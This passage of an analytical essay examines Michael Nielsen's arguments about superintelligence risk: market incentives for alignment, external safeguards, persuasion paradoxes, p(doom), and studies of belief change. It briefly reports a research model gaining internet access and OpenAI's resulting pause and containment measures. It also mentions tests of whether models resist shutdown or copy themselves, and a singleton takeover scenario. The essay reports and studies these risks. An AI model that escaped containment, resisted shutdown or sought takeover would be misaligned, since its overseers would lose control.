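The rule treats all results as equally important, though its author admits they aren't. If one of the nine capability results counts double, the totals become 11 and 110 and the gain disappears. If it counts triple, the ratio falls to 0.099. If Christiano's critics are right about ChatGPT, RLHF would be one of these weightier results, so the rule gives no clear answer in the case that started the argument.

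The ratio also leaves out time. Another forum writer supposes alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, including four pieces of work that each take 25 years because every step depends on the one before. More researchers could finish the rest sooner, but could not shorten those 25 years. Research that brings powerful AI closer could therefore do harm even while the ratio improves.

### How Nielsen's view hardened

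By 2025 Nielsen had largely made up his mind. He now called alignment a subsidiary goal that matters only as part of making ASI safe for humanity. He says an Olympic hopeful in swimming who has weak arms should strengthen them, but a swimmer who trains only for arm strength will become a worse swimmer. Similarly, people who treat control of ASI as the whole task may speed up its arrival and neglect its other dangers.

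His main reason is that most alignment work is market-supplied safety, meaning safety that companies provide because customers, investors or governments reward it. Nielsen (2026) thinks markets supply safety well when the people who pay for a product quickly notice its failures. In air travel, for example, deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on outsiders, as with air pollution. He expects many of the dangers of ASI to be of this kind, hidden in the models for years and hard to blame on any one company.

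Nielsen therefore advises people to work on whatever the market neglects. He says it "almost never makes sense" at the margin to work on safety that the market supplies, because companies will always find people to do it. He also believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

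These two claims are in tension. If companies can always hire someone else, one researcher's decision to join or stay away barely changes how fast AI advances. The advice then rests on what else that person could have done, which is a milder complaint than saying they made extinction more likely. The harsher charge makes more sense against the field as a whole, or against people whose early contributions nobody else was about to make.

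In his postscript, Nielsen reports a different objection from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and his colleague at the Astera Institute. Byrnes argues that ASI might lead to a singleton, a single system that dominates the world. Everything would then depend on what that system was trying to do, so alignment would be the right goal. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and would get plenty of work. He thinks alignment work has probably brought a singleton closer in time but made one less likely overall, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

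Nielsen's reply doesn't fully meet the objection. Customers reward a company for a model that is polite and follows instructions, and they notice at once when it doesn't. They would not notice the danger in a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over. His own account of where markets fail implies that they would undersupply research on that problem, so his advice against alignment work ought to make an exception for it.

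In 2026 Nielsen went further and called the idea of powerful, stably aligned AI systems "an oxymoron". He argues that societies controlled fire by changing building materials, setting up fire services and writing fire codes, rather than by making matches safe. He calls the equivalent work for ASI "external alignment", and warns that such work has historically been slower and more expensive than making a product safe, with less reward from the market. One success he cites is the Pugwash conferences, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat co-founded in the 1950s and which helped bring about nuclear treaties.

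The word "oxymoron" is too strong for Nielsen's argument. He gives good reasons to expect that some powerful systems will lack guardrails, but he doesn't show that any particular system must lose them. The comparison with fire is also less one-sided than he suggests. Manufacturers invented safety matches, which light only on a prepared surface and prevent some fires, though they don't replace the fire code.

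Nielsen says he wishes he knew what to do instead. He judges work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, and he nearly always prefers the second kind, which includes better governance, a pause or slowdown, and defensive technology. Nielsen (2026) also expects surveillance to play a large part, because people usually have to see a problem before they can solve it. But surveillance gives the watchers power over the watched, so he wants designs that protect liberty without relying on a trusted authority. One candidate is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer check data without decrypting it. Companies could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, which could let inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. He says nobody yet knows how to build a whole system on such principles.

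A reader of Nielsen's 2025 essay objected that imperfect defences of this sort only delay the danger, whereas an aligned ASI could offer lasting protection. The same reader conceded that such an ASI would have to replace existing institutions, which would resist it. Nielsen also worries that work on governance and defence will need more and more AI, so even people who follow his advice may strengthen the companies he wants to restrain.

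### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's releases in 2026 fit the first half of his argument well. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the flaw in the HAWK signature scheme, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, citing the model's leap in hacking ability. On 9 June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). The safeguards made a wide release acceptable to the company within about two months. The delay also gave defenders a head start they would not have had if Anthropic had ignored the danger.

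How long such a head start can last depends on open-weight models, which anyone can run and alter because their makers publish the numbers that determine their behaviour. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. One company's guardrails can therefore keep a capability out of general reach for only a few months, unless the makers of open models also withhold it. This supports Nielsen's view that guardrails are temporary, though a few months can be enough to repair software. Such a delay would be of little use against a danger with no quick remedy.

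Other evidence counts against Nielsen, because concern about safety has sometimes slowed companies down. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The company was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. The delay probably cost Anthropic business, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway.

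OpenAI's pause in 2026 is a stronger case, since it affected one of the leading developers. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Safety work gave OpenAI a reason to stop, an effect that Nielsen's account of acceleration leaves out. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and the resulting improvements in containment also make it easier to keep training more powerful models.

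## Why does he doubt that the risk can be proved or disproved?

As a teenager, Nielsen thought time dilation, the slowing of a moving clock relative to one at rest, was obviously wrong. He accepted it only because he could not explain a great many facts without it. Physicists had agreed on it remarkably quickly. He sees nothing like this with ASI, where experts disagree enormously about whether AI could end humanity within a few decades. In 2023 he saw people change their minds about small points but rarely about that question. He thought that if a strong first intuition did shift, it would be because of the person's friends rather than the evidence.

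Nielsen at first put this down to poor work on both sides. He came to think that the problem is simply very hard, like the long dispute over how to understand measurement in quantum mechanics, and that going along with one's group is often a sensible response to weak evidence. He gives three "persuasion paradoxes" to explain why a strong case is so hard to make:

1. The most direct way to argue for the risk is to describe a detailed, concrete path to extinction, but working out such a path creates some of the risk.
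2. A sufficiently strong argument that disaster is coming will probably change what people do, and so help to avert the disaster.
3. Any path to extinction that people can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen says that arguments can create risk, as in the first paradox, and also avert it, as in the second, because what people understand affects what they do.

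### How much detail does a warning need?

Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. He understood the frustration but thought the vagueness was worth preserving. He compares a person who could fill in the details to an employee whose boss has asked for reasons to fire them, because both are better off being incompetent at the task.

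One forum reader called this a false dichotomy, saying that a good argument needs far less detail than even a basic blueprint. Nielsen described a case in 2025 that supports this objection. Some scientists had been working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. In 2024 many of them published a warning in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune defences and spread unchecked, and they publicly gave up the work. They explained the danger well enough to persuade specialists without showing anyone how to make the bacteria.

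A second case supports Nielsen's argument. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. McPhee published the remark, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. So a hint can be enough to start people searching, and how much is safe to reveal depends on what else a would-be attacker lacks.

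Nielsen faced this problem himself in 2026. His talk *Which Future?* included a section on specific viruses that might cause pandemics, as an example of people unexpectedly discovering destructive possibilities. He cut the section from the published text because, although the material was already public, he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. He notes that critics can call a discussion of risk vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them. His case is milder than the one in the paradox, since he had no new path to extinction to reveal, but his readers still didn't get evidence that his audience had heard.

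### Persuading people and being proved right

To illustrate the second paradox, Nielsen imagines that someone in the late 1930s or early 1940s had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would then have been much less likely to build them. He also gives a real example, climate change, where fear of warming has helped drive investment in renewable energy. In 2023 he put the recent growth of renewables at about 15% a year, against a few percent at most for fossil fuels.

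The second paradox prevents a warning from being confirmed later. If people heed the warning and survive, a sceptic can say that there was never any danger, and if they ignore a correct warning of extinction, nobody will be alive to confirm it. But neither example shows that people are hard to persuade, and the paradox cannot explain why the two sides fail to convince each other, because a warning can avert a disaster in this way only if it persuades someone.

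The risk can still be partly confirmed, because scientists can test the steps of a prediction without waiting for the outcome. For example, chemists could show how certain chemicals damaged the ozone layer, even though governments banned those chemicals before the worst happened. With AI, researchers can test whether a model resists being shut down or can copy itself to other computers, long before any system could threaten humanity.

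### Foreseeing the result without the moves

The third paradox resembles the difficulty novelists have in writing convincing characters much cleverer than themselves. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this barrier "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen grants that the wall is not entirely opaque, since an ASI will not be able to break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

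His phrase "by definition" is too strong, because describing a plan can take less ability than inventing it or carrying it out. For example, anyone can describe breaking into a million computer networks at once, but no human team could do it.

People can also predict a result without knowing the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of rogue AI, has long used chess to argue that someone who cannot guess a grandmaster's next move can still be confident that the grandmaster will beat a novice. This is a good answer to people who insist on hearing exactly how an ASI would win. But we are confident about chess because strong players have a long record of beating weak ones, and because the rules leave plenty of room for skill. In noughts and crosses, a genius cannot beat a careful child. The comparison supports the case for the risk only if the real world also contains winning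 moves that a much cleverer player could find, which is what Nielsen asked his oracle.

### Do the paradoxes hinder sceptics as well?

Nielsen says the paradoxes apply to sceptics' arguments too. The lack of any detailed scenario would be a fair reason to doubt the risk of a meteor strike or a natural pandemic. But people worried about ASI have good reason to withhold details, so a sceptic can't conclude much from their absence. The second paradox applies to sceptics less strongly, presumably because a convincing reassurance would lead people to drop their precautions. The third applies fully, since sceptics can't list everything a cleverer mind might try either.

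Nielsen is right that missing details do not refute the risk. But withholding details also shields bad arguments from criticism, because outsiders can't tell whether a worried person is withholding a strong case or has none. Specialists could examine sensitive details in private, though everyone else would then have to trust their conclusions.

Disproof is also sometimes possible, as the 1946 calculation about igniting the atmosphere showed. Such calculations can go wrong. Nielsen's example is Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged one of the reactions. Still, the designers had a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate with, and nobody has a comparable theory of what an ASI could discover or would do.

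### The "probability of doom"

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Nielsen calls the idea a "conceptual hazard", meaning that just using it can lead to mistakes. Humanity's choices could make doom almost certain or extremely unlikely, yet he kept hearing people at AI companies quote the number as if their own choices didn't affect it. He thinks its main use is marketing, because others stop and think when a respected person gives a very high or very low number.

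One forum commenter replied that it is useful to ask whether a country will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm its hospitals, although both depend heavily on what people do. The commenter also thought that low estimates did harm by making people at AI companies complacent. Another commenter put the chance that any human will be alive in 100 years at 7%, but at 98% if all AI research somehow stopped. Giving both numbers makes the role of human choice explicit, because the gap between them is an estimate of how much one choice matters. Nielsen's own forecast of when ASI will arrive depends on stated assumptions about policy and war. His objection therefore applies only to estimates given without such conditions.

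A further problem is that one number can hide quite different views. A commenter who shared Nielsen's dislike of p(doom) suggested asking two questions instead: how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and how hard it will be to align. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability also conceals how much the speaker simply doesn't know. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank:

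- The evidence for a star covers one face in six, or about 17%.
- The evidence against a star covers two faces in six, or about 33%.
- The remaining three faces, or 50%, are unknown.

Someone who has to give a single probability will probably judge by the faces they have seen and say one in three. That answer depends only on the ratio of evidence for to evidence against, so people with very different amounts of evidence can give the same one. For example, a person could give a 25% probability of catastrophe with 25% of the evidence for it, 75% against and no ignorance, or with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in the case of AI and recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is on each side.

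### Does argument change minds?

Researchers can test Nielsen's claim that people rarely change their minds about the large question. The blogger Scott Alexander ran such a test in 2016 and reported the results in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In his open invitation on the blog, *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he especially welcomed people who thought the subject was stupid, but most of the roughly 3,600 participants already knew it fairly well. The last digit of each person's birth date determined whether they read one of four essays on AI risk or a control essay on another subject.

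On average, concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. All four essays beat the control by about the same amount. A month later about two-thirds of the gain remained, though roughly a third of the participants had dropped out. One reader suspected that some of the effect was politeness, since people could tell what the essays were meant to do.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence. After the talk, the moderator put counterarguments to the speaker, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 54 did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two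 lowered theirs. The study is weak evidence about people in general because it had no control group, the audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers, and Soares was the speaker.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, and encouraged them to give reasons that would improve one another's forecasts. They still disagreed widely. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts gave much higher figures.

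The institute followed this with a study of 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They read, wrote and talked to each other over eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many said that something other than the other side's arguments had changed their views. Yet each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement.

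The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between them by only about 1.2 points. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm here includes outcomes short of extinction.

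These findings fit Nielsen's observation that few people change their minds about existential risk, but they give less support to his explanation that people follow their group. Both sides said they would learn a lot if their peers changed their minds, but that could reflect either loyalty or a reasonable respect for well-informed people. The sceptics also said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them where theory had not, which suggests that they don't ignore evidence. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report concluded, more harshly, that an argument is probably not good enough if it cannot persuade people chosen for their good predictions. That is a serious point, although nobody knows whether skill at predicting the next few years carries over to the next century.

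Argument can be more persuasive when there are plenty of facts to draw on. In experiments on belief in conspiracy theories, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with an AI were far less effective when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. In one version, average belief fell by about ten points from around 82. This supports Nielsen's view that the risk from ASI is hard to prove or disprove mainly because of the evidence, not the people considering it.

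Forecasters have also revised their answers to the narrower question of when powerful AI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives forecasts of when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. For AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, a broader milestone, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' 2050. These were not the same people as in 2023, but the figures suggest that superforecasters' doubts about catastrophe do not come from expecting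 slow progress.

### Intuition and simple models

Nielsen's later explanations of why people take sides depend less on loyalty. In 2023 he listed self-interest among the reasons, but by 2025 he thought this too glib. Many people who worry about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and sceptics have far more interest in staying alive than in getting rich. He now thinks people sincerely start from different assumptions and need different amounts of evidence to be convinced.

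Some of those assumptions come from a person's field. Nielsen wrote in late 2023 that there are no experts on ASI, just as there were no experts on automobiles in the eighteenth century. Economists think about jobs and wealth, and security experts think about new ways to break into systems. A physicist who has studied how simple rules produce chain reactions and superfluids will more readily believe that nature holds further surprises. Nielsen warns that some of the firmest believers in the risk take their intuitions from science fiction instead.

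Expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. The people who built the bomb were experts too, so it is hard to know beforehand whose expertise applies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study found a similar difference in starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that humans have driven many large animals extinct. The worried group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. But nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried group were experts recommended by the study's funder and the effective altruism community. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of people's training from the effect of their social circles.

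Nielsen compares the dispute to one about the climate in the early twentieth century. Svante Arrhenius had calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Knut Ångström thought that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Both were leading scientists, and they disagreed because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Further work on those models and many more observations led to the modern consensus in the 1980s and 1990s.

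Nielsen thinks the study of ASI is still at the stage of simple models, and better ones will be harder to build because an ASI might do something decisive that nobody could have predicted. The climate case is still more hopeful than his paradoxes, because scientists settled the dispute over climate change without waiting for a catastrophe, and while people were already starting to act on the warning. But that took most of a century, and Nielsen thinks ASI is likely within three decades, perhaps much sooner.
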